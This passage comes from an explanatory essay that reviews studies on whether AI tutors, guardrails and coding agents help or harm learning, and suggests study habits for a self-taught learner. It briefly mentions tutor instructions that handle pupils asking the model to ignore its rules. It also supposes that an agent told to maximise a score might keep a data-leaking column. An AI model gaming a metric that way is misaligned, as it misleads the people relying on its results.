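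When asked what training they would like in future, 40% of the players with the button chose "no tips", the most popular choice. Glessmer interprets this as a wish not to be tempted. But "no tips" would also remove the alerts that the more successful group had learned with.

Most of the loss came from requests about positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about trivial positions, or ones far too hard, caused little loss. This pattern fits the older research on productive effort, but it is less certain than the difference between the two groups because players chose when to ask.

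### Control, or the answer itself?

Poulidis and his co-authors blame the learners' control over when to get help. But the button also gave players a kind of help that the others never got, because it let them see the best move before making their own. A button that called up only an alert might have done no harm, and a program that showed the best move at times set by the program might have done a lot. Researchers would need to test at least one of those versions to separate the effect of control from the effect of the kind of help.

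Other research also suggests that learners don't always use their freedom badly. In the textbook experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students who could ask an AI tutor from the start did better than those who had to read first. Those students could ask about the text, but they couldn't have the tutor take the exam for them. Chess is almost the opposite case, because the best move is short, certainly good, and complete without any explanation. A coding agent's output is more like the chess move, since it's a finished piece of work that Ines can check by clicking on it.

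Taking the decision away from learners may also have a downside. In one of the two five-week experiments in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), 121 physics students had to use a system that recommended exercises. Weak students who got AI-written hints improved by 0.67 SD. Strong students gained nothing, and their ability to regulate their own learning fell by 0.48 SD. These subgroups are small, but the result is a reason for caution. Ines needs to be able to direct her own studies, and she may not get better at it if a program always does it for her.

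### Twelve fractions with AI and three without

People may keep using AI even when they know it is bad for them because it makes working alone feel harder afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited through an online platform.

In the first experiment, people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, that gradually became harder. Some had an AI assistant, running on GPT-5, for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost access to it without warning and had to do the last three problems alone. The comparison group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and the pay was the same however many they solved. The second experiment repeated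 this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the final problems, after 10 to 15 minutes in all.

| | Fractions | Fractions, repeated | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, comparison group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Gap in SD | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
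| Skipped, comparison group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Gap in SD | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The left-hand column exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But with an assistant, people who couldn't do fractions still solved them. Only 6 of the 191 people with AI were excluded, against 43 of the 163 without it, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the repeat, everyone took a short test first, and similar shares of both groups dropped out. The gap in solved problems was then about a third as large, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

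In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in solved problems. So even if people would have solved every problem they skipped, giving up explains only about half of the gap. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because people who had copied 11 or 12 solutions had practised less.

Liu and colleagues asked people in the repeat how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and those who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, far more than the comparison group. Leaving the assistant unused can't have taught them fractions, so they must have been more able or more motivated from the start, although the three easy problems on the first test hadn't revealed it. The people who asked for answers may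 also have been less able or less motivated to begin with, which could explain some of their lower score.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of persistence, though the experiments tested neither. People who have got answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so that ordinary effort feels harder and each use of AI makes the next more tempting. People who never work alone may also not find out what they are capable of, which would make it harder for Ines to judge her own ability and to keep going.

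Glessmer has a simpler explanation. The participants were earning about $3 on an online platform however hard they tried, and they had just been encouraged to use AI. When it was taken away, they had no reason to start thinking, and she writes that she wouldn't have wanted to either. She doubts that the effect would outlast the session. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group had the same flat pay and skipped less. But losing a helpful assistant is more annoying than losing nothing. In the later two experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it had contained only general tips or solutions they had already seen, which few people would miss.

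Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use. If it does build up, they would expect the number of requests to rise, as it did in the chess study. But requests could also have risen because the players got used to a convenient button.

### Ten weeks of first-year requests

Outside experiments, students seem to switch between delegating work to AI and doing it themselves. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, analysed 962 requests that 105 first-year students at the University of Sydney made to AI systems during a software engineering course. The course allowed AI, and each week students either declared that they hadn't used it or handed in a journal of their conversations with it.

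Shakiba and Chaffey sorted the requests by what the student had contributed, ignoring the AI's replies. In 15.8% of requests, the student contributed nothing, for example by pasting in the assignment or typing "fix it". Another 25.1% were questions that any student might have asked, such as what a primary key is. In the rest, students asked for a specific component, set conditions for the result, asked what had caused a fault in their own system, or compared possible designs.

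Among 27 students who kept the journal regularly, about a third of the variation in how much they contributed was between students, and two thirds was within the same student. The typical student used five of the six kinds of request. So whether a student delegates may depend more on the situation than on character, and the stage of the project mattered most. Students compared designs early on and diagnosed faults once they had something that could fail. Delegation made up 19.8% of requests in weeks with a deadline and 13.3% in other weeks, but the difference could have been due to chance once Shakiba and Chaffey allowed for some students making many more requests than others.

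The share of pure delegation also didn't climb the way the chess players' requests did. It was 15% in the first week of the analysis and peaked at 23.5% in the week of the mid-semester quiz. It fell to 10–11% in weeks 8 to 10 of the course, then rose to about 20% in the last two weeks, when the final project was due.

This is milder than the experimental results, but students chose which conversations to hand in and knew their lecturers would read them, even though the journals weren't graded. Shakiba and Chaffey also didn't measure learning, so they can't say whether students delegated the right things. Asking AI to diagnose a fault may show thought, but a student who never has to find a fault alone may still miss the most useful practice. The journal also asked students how they had checked each answer and what they would find hardest to do again without AI. Students who answer these questions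 every week are already watching their own learning, which may partly explain why so few of the requests were pure delegation.

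## Do tutoring modes and guardrails protect learning?

Many AI tutors have guardrails, which are built-in limits that make the tutor offer hints or questions instead of answers that learners would be better off working out themselves. In one large trial, guardrails prevented harm, but the evidence is mixed on whether they help people learn more.

### How a chatbot becomes a tutor

Developers of older tutoring programs, such as the Cognitive Tutors, had to build in explicit teaching rules. Developers of tutors based on language models mostly describe in plain language how the tutor should behave, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). They put this description before the conversation, where the learner usually doesn't see it.

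Bastani, Bastani and colleagues built a maths tutor on OpenAI's GPT-4 and published its instructions in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The tutor must ask what the pupil has done so far and may not help until she tells it. It then points out mistakes and gives hints, starting with the smallest possible, but never the whole solution. If she gives the right answer without help, it asks her to explain how she got it. The instructions also cover pupils who ask the tutor to play a role or ignore its rules.

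Teachers wrote out the steps for this problem: the given line has a slope of 2/3, and a parallel line has the same slope, so the equation is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. They also listed likely mistakes. For example, if a pupil says the slope is 2, the tutor should warn her that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

Ines could give her coding agent rules like the ones about hints. LeetCoach already works much like this, and Naboulsi's course does to some extent. But she couldn't write the teachers' part, because she doesn't know the solutions or the typical mistakes.

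### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues tested the tutor with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

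The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbook, some also had the guarded tutor, and the rest had a plain chatbot, also based on GPT-4. The chatbot's instructions described it as a tutor too, but told it to follow the pupil's instructions carefully, so a pupil who asked for the answer usually got one. The table shows average scores, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences between classes.

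| | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems (AI allowed in two groups) | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam (no AI) | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) compared pupils who practised with a plain chatbot, a guarded tutor or only books. Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the guarded tutor than with only books. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those with only books, a loss of about 0.19 standard deviations. By the usual formula, the true loss could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points.

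Pupils with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as those with books but did no better on the exam. The plausible range for the difference in exam scores runs from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher, so any benefit was probably small. Accounts of the study often present the guarded tutor as a success, and it did avoid the loss seen with the plain chatbot. Pupils with the guarded tutor thought it had improved their exam results, and those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had done worse.

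Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot did harm because pupils mostly copied its answers. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?", while pupils with the guarded tutor wrote more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried the problems themselves or asked for help with them. The plain chatbot might also have taught pupils wrong methods, since GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. But the researchers found no clear sign that pupils did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning.

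A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, so pupils with a plain chatbot would score much higher in practice sessions today. If copying was the problem, that wouldn't necessarily help them on the exam.

However, the guarded tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions and lists of mistakes, which the other tool lacked. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A chatbot with the same materials and no ban on giving answers might have done as well or better.

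### Ten minutes of reading first

Guardrails can also control when a learner gets help. In the textbook experiment by Fischer and colleagues, some students had to read for ten of their 25 minutes before they could use the AI tutor. They scored 0.13 SD higher than students with only the book, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than the book-only group.

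The gap between the two tutor groups is uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time. So the trial is good evidence that free access helped, but weaker evidence that the wait did harm.

The students with free access still read the book, for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything, and then asked gradually more questions. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, and fewer as time went on. Fischer and colleagues think these questions had built up while the students were reading. If Ines doesn't understand a term on the first page of an article, waiting ten minutes to ask about it may make the other pages harder to understand too.

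Most students would have chosen the rule that didn't help. When asked how long someone should read before using the tutor, they said 15 to 17 minutes on average. The wait also didn't lower their confidence, since both tutor groups expected about equally good results.

This trial and the Turkish one contradict each other less than they seem to. Fischer and colleagues limited when students could ask, while Bastani and colleagues limited what the tutor would reveal. The benefits in Fischer's trial also seemed to go mainly to students who rarely procrastinated or didn't much mind being bored, though the researchers call that only suggestive. Pupils who had to finish graded exercises may have been more tempted to copy.

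### Five trials with and without limits

Contractor and Reyes summarise 14 trials that compared AI with no AI on unaided tests. Several of these trials also tested a limited and an unlimited version of the AI side by side. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java exercise with an AI tutor that guided them in steps, with ordinary ChatGPT, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more. The researchers could analyse only 275 of the 452 students assigned to groups.

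Hou and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates an AI assistant to review material on construction engineering, and gave some of them a structured way to write their requests. In the Esperanto experiment by Franco and colleagues, the only limit was a short text advising students to use AI for learning. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored above or below students who had no AI.

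| Trial | The limit | AI without the limit | AI with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints only, plus teachers' notes | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Ten minutes of reading first | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Bassner and colleagues | Guidance in steps | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Hou and colleagues | A set way of writing requests | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Franco and colleagues | Written advice | 0.04 | −0.12 |

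A simple average of the five trials gives 0.05 SD without limits and 0.16 SD with them. That difference depends entirely on Hou's trial, which had only 95 students in three groups. Without it, the averages are 0.05 and −0.02. In three of the five trials, students with the limit did worse than those without it, though usually only slightly. The limits differ too much for the averages to mean much, but these results give no reason to think that restricting an AI tool improves learning in general.

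### When the finished text is the lesson

The case for guardrails depends on the assumption that people learn less when they put in less effort. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Coach not crutch* by giving people finished text. They note that Khan Academy made the same assumption when it designed its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to withhold full solutions.

In one experiment, 2,238 people recruited online read a short lesson on five rules of professional writing, such as using no more words than necessary. One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter on their own. A second group had an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the rules, and they could edit the result. A third group didn't practise. Then everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

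During practice, the people with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone and said they had made less effort, but they wrote better letters on the test, by 0.38 SD. The gap was 0.41 SD a day later, when the people who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised at all. Most people in a separate group had predicted that practising alone would teach more.

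Another experiment showed why. People who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, and couldn't edit it, improved as much as those who had used the tool. In a third experiment, people who used the tool did 0.20 SD better than people who got feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years of experience.

These results are less impressive than they sound. An AI model graded the letters on the same five rules the tool applied, so people who practised with the tool had seen examples of what the grader rewarded. When other people read pairs of letters from the first experiment and chose whom to interview, they chose the writer 54% of the time if that person had practised with the tool and 50% of the time if that person had practised alone. In the comparison with the editors, readers had no preference. Practising alone also took only about four minutes, which left little time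 to learn.

Even so, the finding fits older research on worked examples. The test, though given just one day later, also adds some evidence, since several studies that found harm ended after an hour.

Lira and colleagues doubt that the benefit extends to mathematics and programming. Readers can see what makes a good letter good, but the answer to a maths problem rarely shows how someone found it. Ines might therefore learn a lot by asking for a model version of her half-page summary and comparing it with her own. A finished login for her website would teach her less, because the code doesn't show which designs a programmer rejected or how to find a fault in it. In Turkey, moreover, the plain chatbot often gave pupils whole solutions, which they apparently copied without studying.

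### Learning modes from the AI companies

Since 2025, companies have built tutoring into their ordinary products. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that Ines can select from a menu. In this mode, ChatGPT asks about her level and goal, explains a topic in short sections, responds to her questions with hints and further questions, and sets quizzes. OpenAI wrote the mode's instructions with teachers and scientists. At launch, it hadn't yet trained the model itself to behave this way, and it warned of "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations".

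Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed people in a learning version of ChatGPT if they say they are under 18 or its system estimates that they are, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. In October it announced flashcards and quizzes for these users in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Quizzes are a form of recall practice, which has better evidence behind it than hints do.

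Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial of it in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, run by the team behind LearnLM, Google's teaching model. For eight weeks, some classes used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons, while the others had ordinary lessons. The pupils with Guided Learning scored 0.26 SD higher on an unaided test at the end.

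That is a useful gain, and the trial lasted eight weeks, much longer than most experiments. But Google was testing its own product, in classrooms with teachers, against lessons without AI. The trial doesn't show whether pupils would have learned less with ordinary Gemini, which Ines needs to know to decide whether to switch the feature on. No published trial seems to have compared ChatGPT's study mode with ordinary ChatGPT either.

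It's also unclear how well models keep to the role of tutor. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights on maths, physics and chemistry. The share of conversations with teaching failures, such as revealing too much or confirming a misconception, rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer ones. Larger models weren't reliably better. The test didn't cover the companies' own learning modes, which run on stronger models. But a model can start out as a careful tutor and later give away the answer, and a learner who keeps asking for it will be in the kind of long conversation where failures were more common.

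One result from the British trial is more encouraging. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted for pupils and approved the vast majority without edits, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). But a tutor's approval of a message doesn't prove that the pupil learned from it.

### The off switch

Pupils in Turkey couldn't get around the guarded tutor, because their laptops opened straight into it and a teacher and an IT assistant watched to make sure that nobody opened anything else. Ines works unsupervised, so if study mode asks her what she thinks a database does, she can turn it off and get the answer. OpenAI lists switching it on and off mid-conversation among study mode's features, and told Education Week (2025) that nothing stopped students from doing so. Even if she couldn't turn it off, Ines could open another chatbot or ask her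 coding agent.

The people who most need a guardrail are probably the most likely to turn it off. In a survey of science and engineering students cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Students who want shortcuts have little reason to leave study mode on, and the rest hardly need it. Chess players who could press a button to see the best move did so more and more often, though they knew it was bad for them.

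But Ines sometimes has good reason to switch the guardrail off. When two components of her site need different versions of a third, guiding questions would only waste more of her evening. If a tutor never gives the full solution, someone working alone may never see it, whereas a pupil can go through it with a teacher afterwards. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* reports that no earlier study had examined whether tutors with guardrails adapt their help when a student stays stuck.

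Designers could also leave the answers available and help people notice how they use them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested such feedback and found that it led people to hand over less of their thinking to an AI assistant. This may be more realistic than blocking answers for adults who can always open another tool, although they could ignore the feedback too.

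## How can a person learning alone use agents and still understand the work?

Ines can turn off any guardrail, so what she learns depends mostly on her own habits. The table lists six that researchers and programmers recommend, with the best support for each. Correlational studies are weaker support than trials because their participants chose how to work. Nobody seems to have tested all six habits together.

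| Habit | What Ines does | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to learn | Lists what she must be able to do herself and what the agent may do | Theory |
| Attempt or predict first | Writes down her own idea, or the result she expects, before asking | Small trials with conflicting results |
| Explanation before code | Asks how a solution works before she sees it | Correlation |
| Inspect changes one by one | Explains each change in her own words before accepting it | One small trial |
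| Rebuild a piece | Writes an important part again in an empty file, without notes | Theory and practitioners' opinion |
| Test herself later | Answers questions or repairs faults days later, without AI | Trials, including one with an AI agent |

### What supports each habit

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested a strict way to make people inspect an AI's changes. The 78 participants, mostly students, knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, a library for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build a course timetable. One group coded by hand, and another had an AI assistant in the editor. A third had the same assistant, but the editor blocked each larger piece of AI code until the person explained how it worked. A second AI model marked the explanations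 and answered weak ones with guiding questions. It rejected explanations that only described what the user would see, such as a course appearing in a list after a click. People needed 2.4 attempts on average.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a bug in everyone's program that made courses vanish when the user reloaded the page. Within 30 minutes, 16 of the 26 people who had explained their code fixed the bug, compared with 6 of the 26 who had used AI freely and 18 of the 26 who had coded by hand.

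With such small groups, the gap of 38 percentage points between the two AI groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63. The editor's questions had also covered how the code handled updates, which is what the fault broke, and the repair task came right after the building. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that part of the gain may have come from slowing people down. Still, the study is the best evidence that someone can let AI write the code and understand it afterwards.

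The evidence that it helps to read changes without explaining them is weaker. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 graduate students extended an unfamiliar program with and without Copilot, and those who understood the program better had inspected and revised the code more often. Ines would do better to write a sentence or two explaining why each change works, then ask a separate chat what she has missed.

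Asking for the explanation first makes sense because people tend to skip it otherwise. When a tool for beginners sent explanations and code together, users went straight to the code, according to *Flowcode* (2026). The developers changed the tool to reveal one step at a time and leave blanks in the code for the learner to fill in. In Sankaranarayanan's free-AI group, the six people who repaired the fault had asked for about four explanations each, while the others had asked for almost none. Those six may have asked because they already understood more, as in the Trio experiment.

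*Struggle First, Prompt Later* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) tested the effect of attempting a problem before asking ChatGPT. Sixty statistics students had to work out whether password strength differed between a company's departments, using a method they had only partly learned. A randomly chosen half had to answer questions about the problem before they could open ChatGPT. That group scored 91.9 on a test at the end of the session, and the others scored 78.6, a gap of 1.54 standard deviations. The gap is suspiciously large, and may be inflated because the opening questions pointed students to the ideas that mattered and the researchers left out anyone who skipped them.

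Other trials found no such benefit. Fischer's students did no better when they had to read first. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 Americans practised judging health claims, some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI's answer, and the evidence-first group did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. Still, a guess takes Ines only two minutes and gives her something to compare with the agent's result.

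Decades of evidence support recalling material after a delay as a way to learn. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, tested it with an AI agent. After a shared lesson, 89 students had three practice sessions with the agent over seven weeks. In one group, the agent asked questions and adapted them to earlier answers. In the second, it asked a fixed list of questions and gave no feedback. In the third, students asked the agent whatever they liked. The three groups scored 78.2, 74.6 and 67.3 respectively on the final test, and only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant. The students who directed their own sessions, as Ines does, also showed the least effort during practice.

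An agent could write Ines's test questions too, but a low score may not always mean she misunderstood the work. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites research in which students sometimes scored lower on AI-written questions that experts had approved. Or she could use the method from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* and have an agent hide four faults in a copy of her code.

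The other two habits rest mainly on theory. Sankaranarayanan, following Paul Kirschner, distinguishes offloading chores from outsourcing the thinking a learner needs to practise. Beginners can't easily tell the two apart, as Ines found with her form, so a course outline is a better source for her list than her own guesses. Rebuilding a piece of code makes learners both recall it and produce it themselves. This might help people like Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users, who had trouble recalling their own code, but no trial seems to have tested it.

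### Two weeks with a small neural network

Suppose Ines can write short Python programs and keeps coming across studies that use neural networks to predict antibiotic resistance. She decides to train and evaluate a small network so that she can judge such studies. She has a public file on 10,000 anonymised urine samples. The file records each patient's age, ward and prescriptions, and whether the bacteria resisted a common antibiotic. The bacteria were resistant in 20% of the samples. The numbers in this example are made up.

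The network multiplies these facts by adjustable numbers, called weights, and combines the results into a probability of resistance. During training, the program compares that probability with the laboratory result, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds the network may have memorised its training samples, so Ines has to test it on samples that weren't used in training.

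| Day | Task | Who does it | Why | Check without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what to learn: dividing the data, training, judging the result | Ines | Only she knows her goal | On day 14 she can do everything on the list |
| 1 | Install the software and load the file | Coding agent | It isn't on her list | She restarts the computer and gets the project running |
| 2–3 | Find studies that predict resistance | Research agent searches, Ines reads the methods of two | She lacks the search terms, but comparing methods is part of judging results | With the report closed, she explains why the two studies got different scores |
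| 4 | Divide the samples into a training set and a test set | Ines, then the agent criticises her plan | A mistake here spoils every later result | She explains on paper why all of one patient's samples belong in the same set |
| 5–6 | Write the training program | Coding agent, in small steps, explaining each one first | She couldn't invent it, so she needs a worked example | She predicts what happens if the program never clears the corrections from the previous round |
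| 7 | Write it again in an empty file | Ines | She has to be able to produce it | Her program runs, and its error falls during training |
| 8–9 | Judge the result | Ines predicts the score and chooses the measure, the agent draws charts | She needs this to read the studies | She works out by hand how many resistant samples the network missed |
| 10–11 | Try 20 sizes of network | Coding agent | After the first few, repetition teaches her little | She picks out from the charts which networks have memorised their samples |
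| 14 | Find four faults that the agent hid in a copy | Ines, after two days off | A test straight after practice would flatter her | She finds them and says how each would have changed the result |

If Ines gets stuck halfway on day 7, she can look up the missing part, close the file and try again two days later. If she can't begin, she needs a second worked example before she goes on.

Before the first evaluation, the pharmacist writes down that she expects the network to be right about 85% of the time, because a program that always answered "not resistant" would be right 80% of the time. The agent reports 97%. She might have celebrated if she hadn't made a prediction, but the gap makes her look through the columns, and she finds one for the antibiotic each patient took home. Doctors choose that drug after they see the laboratory result, so the network could work out the answer from the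 prescription. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage. A pharmacist is well placed to notice it, but an agent told to get the highest possible score might have kept the column.

Without that column, the network is right about 840 of 1,000 test samples, or 84%. But 200 of those samples are resistant, and the network flags only 70 of them, along with 30 that aren't resistant. It misses the other 130 resistant infections, and those patients might get a drug that doesn't work. If Ines can do this calculation herself, then the next time a study reports 84% accuracy, she can ask how many resistant infections the model missed.

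### The fifth network, and a colleague who only wants a forecast

Once Ines has passed a check twice, some days apart, she could reasonably hand that task to the agent. This is a rule of thumb, but it fits the finding that worked examples lose their advantage as people improve. Her colleague Peter, who orders medicines, doesn't want to learn any of this. He wants a forecast of how many packs the hospital will need next month.

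| Task | Ines's first network | Ines's fifth network | Peter's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the data | Ines, with criticism from the agent | Ines sets the rule, the agent applies it | Agent, but Peter keeps the last three months to himself |
| Training program | Agent explains, Ines rebuilds it | Agent | Agent |
| Judging the result | Ines | Ines | Peter |
| Check without AI | After each task | She rebuilds one piece every month or two | He compares the forecast with the months he kept back |

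Ines should keep dividing the data and judging the result herself the longest, because mistakes there make the score look better without producing an error message, as the prescription column did.

Peter needs to know whether the network beats ordering the same amount as last month, which he can check with a calculator. He doesn't need to know how it learns. *(Im)Paired Programming* also accepts that a quick result may be enough for some personal projects, but points out that many beginners start such projects to gain experience. If Peter hopes to build the next forecast himself, he should work as Ines does.

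### Finding someone to ask the questions

Ines chooses her own checks, so she may avoid testing what she can't do. Three university courses in 2025 and 2026 tried ways of making students account for work that AI could have done for them.

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in which an AI system examined 247 students on their own code. Students could use AI for the exercises. In each of 546 sittings, a student had 16 minutes to answer three written questions about particular lines of the code they had submitted. The system might point to the line that starts four new processes and ask whether the program notices if one fails to start. Good answers led to harder questions. One model then graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and another graded the code without seeing the transcript.

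Most students scored close to 100 on the course's automatic tests, so the tests hardly distinguished between them. Scores on the AI examination varied widely. They correlated with students' average grades in their degree (0.42) but not with the quality of the code they had handed in (−0.07), so code quality was a poor guide to whether a student could explain the code. The system cost at most $1.37 per sitting in model fees.

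Sarne and colleagues tested whether such an examination is feasible, but didn't measure whether students learned from it or how human examiners would have graded them. Students' scores on two examinations had a correlation of only 0.31, so a single examination is a rough measure. The system also made mistakes. Staff upheld 16 of 23 appeals, and the model that reviewed code wrongly deducted points in 148 of 216 reviews for a fault in a file that staff had supplied.

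Ines could copy the questioning by opening a fresh chat, giving it her code and asking for three questions about specific lines, one at a time, with no hints until she has answered. She could also use the examiners' scale, which gives an answer 5 for explaining what the code does and why, 3 for explaining only what it does, and 1 for contradicting the code. But course staff removed about 15% of the system's topics as unsuitable, and she has nobody to do that for her.

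*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor et al., 2026) describes a first programming course at Utah State University in which 96 students could use AI as much as they liked. After each weekly assignment, they had to explain their program to a teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview, which counted for 70% of the assignment's grade.

Students pasted in 68% of their code, up from 61% the year before, when the course banned AI. They spent about as long on the assignments as before. Their scores on the same two supervised exams didn't change significantly from the previous two years, and the roughly 2% improvement on the first exam could be due to chance. About 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code, though many complained that some assistants were harsher than others.

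More AI use didn't visibly harm exam results, but the interviews may not be the reason. The course also replaced lectures with videos and in-class exercises, and its students were compared with different students from earlier years. Many of those earlier students had probably used AI despite the ban, judging by how much they pasted.

The interview plan is easy to copy. The student first explains the problem and the solution in plain English with the code hidden, then goes through the code. A friend who can't program could ask Ines the first set of questions and would probably notice if her answers made no sense.

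Small-group tutorials have the strongest evidence, because *What's Old Is New* (Duchi, Hartog and Sun, 2026) reports a randomized trial of them. In a probability course at Stanford, half the students were assigned to meet weekly in groups of four with a tutor. Each student had to solve a problem at the board without notes, learning which one only when their turn came. The problems were new variants of the homework. For example, a student who had worked out the chance of a flush in poker for homework might have to work out the chance that two bridge partners hold at least ten cards of one suit. Tutors graded these students on effort, and their written homework no longer counted. The other students handed in homework for a grade and could attend ordinary sessions with teaching assistants.

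Among the 66 students who agreed to take part in the study, the tutorial group averaged 72.7% on the midterm and the comparison group 58.4%. On the final exam, the averages were 59.5% and 50.0%. These are large differences, but students in the comparison group could skip their sessions, so the tutorial group may have spent more time with a teacher. Duchi and colleagues can't tell whether the new problems, the explaining or being in a group made the difference. They suspect that AI has made ordinary homework less effective, but the experiment didn't test this.

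Ines could set up something similar on a video call with two or three other learners. An agent could write the variants, such as one about judging a network that predicts a disease found in only 2% of patients. Without a tutor, though, the group might agree on a wrong answer.

### Keeping it up when the agent is quicker

In *Agentic Skill Decay*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that this kind of practice now has to be deliberate. He says he learned his trade through thousands of small tasks, trying an idea, watching it fail, looking up why and trying again. Agents can let a learner skip most of this. If he were new to the industry, he would form a hypothesis before prompting, ask "why" a lot, read the changes, predict what might fail and sometimes work through a problem by hand. He also asks agents to teach him when they build something he doesn't understand, such as 3D graphics.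 This is one experienced programmer's opinion, but his point that people learn little when nothing goes wrong matches what Shen and Tamkin suspected about errors.

Osmani also concedes that most people never ask an agent to teach them, some because they don't know they can and others because they feel pressure to finish quickly. Among the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, although nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. A bad experience evidently isn't enough to change the habit, just as knowing better wasn't enough for the chess players with the button. If Ines's method depends on her willpower every evening, she will probably abandon it during a busy week.

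A reminder of how much help they have requested may help people learning alone. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only if they asked. Between problems, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. The message cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of solving problems on a later unaided test by about 50%, so someone who would have solved half of those problems would solve about 60%. Other people got 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help but only 1 point if they had asked for the whole solution, and this made no detectable difference. The experiment was short, but Ines could try the same idea by having an agent count how often she accepted a change without explaining it and show her the number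 at the start of each evening.

A person learning alone can ignore a number more easily than an appointment to explain the work. The students in Utah and at Stanford knew that someone would question them within days. If Ines promises to explain her project to a colleague for ten minutes every other Friday, she has a reason to understand it before each meeting.

She can also save her effort for the parts that matter. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 72% of the people who had to explain their code initially called this annoying or an obstacle. They took about 65 minutes, compared with 48 for those who used AI freely, while those who coded by hand used nearly all of their 90 minutes without finishing. Explaining the code is worth the extra time when she needs to understand how her login works, but not when she has only changed a button's color.

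## How much does a person still need to understand?

The habits that keep Ines thinking all take time, and she may wonder whether they are worth it. If agents will soon build any website she can describe, perhaps she can skip learning about databases, just as she never learned how her phone works. Programmers and mathematicians face the same question in their own work, and they disagree about what understanding is for.

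### Agents as the next compiler

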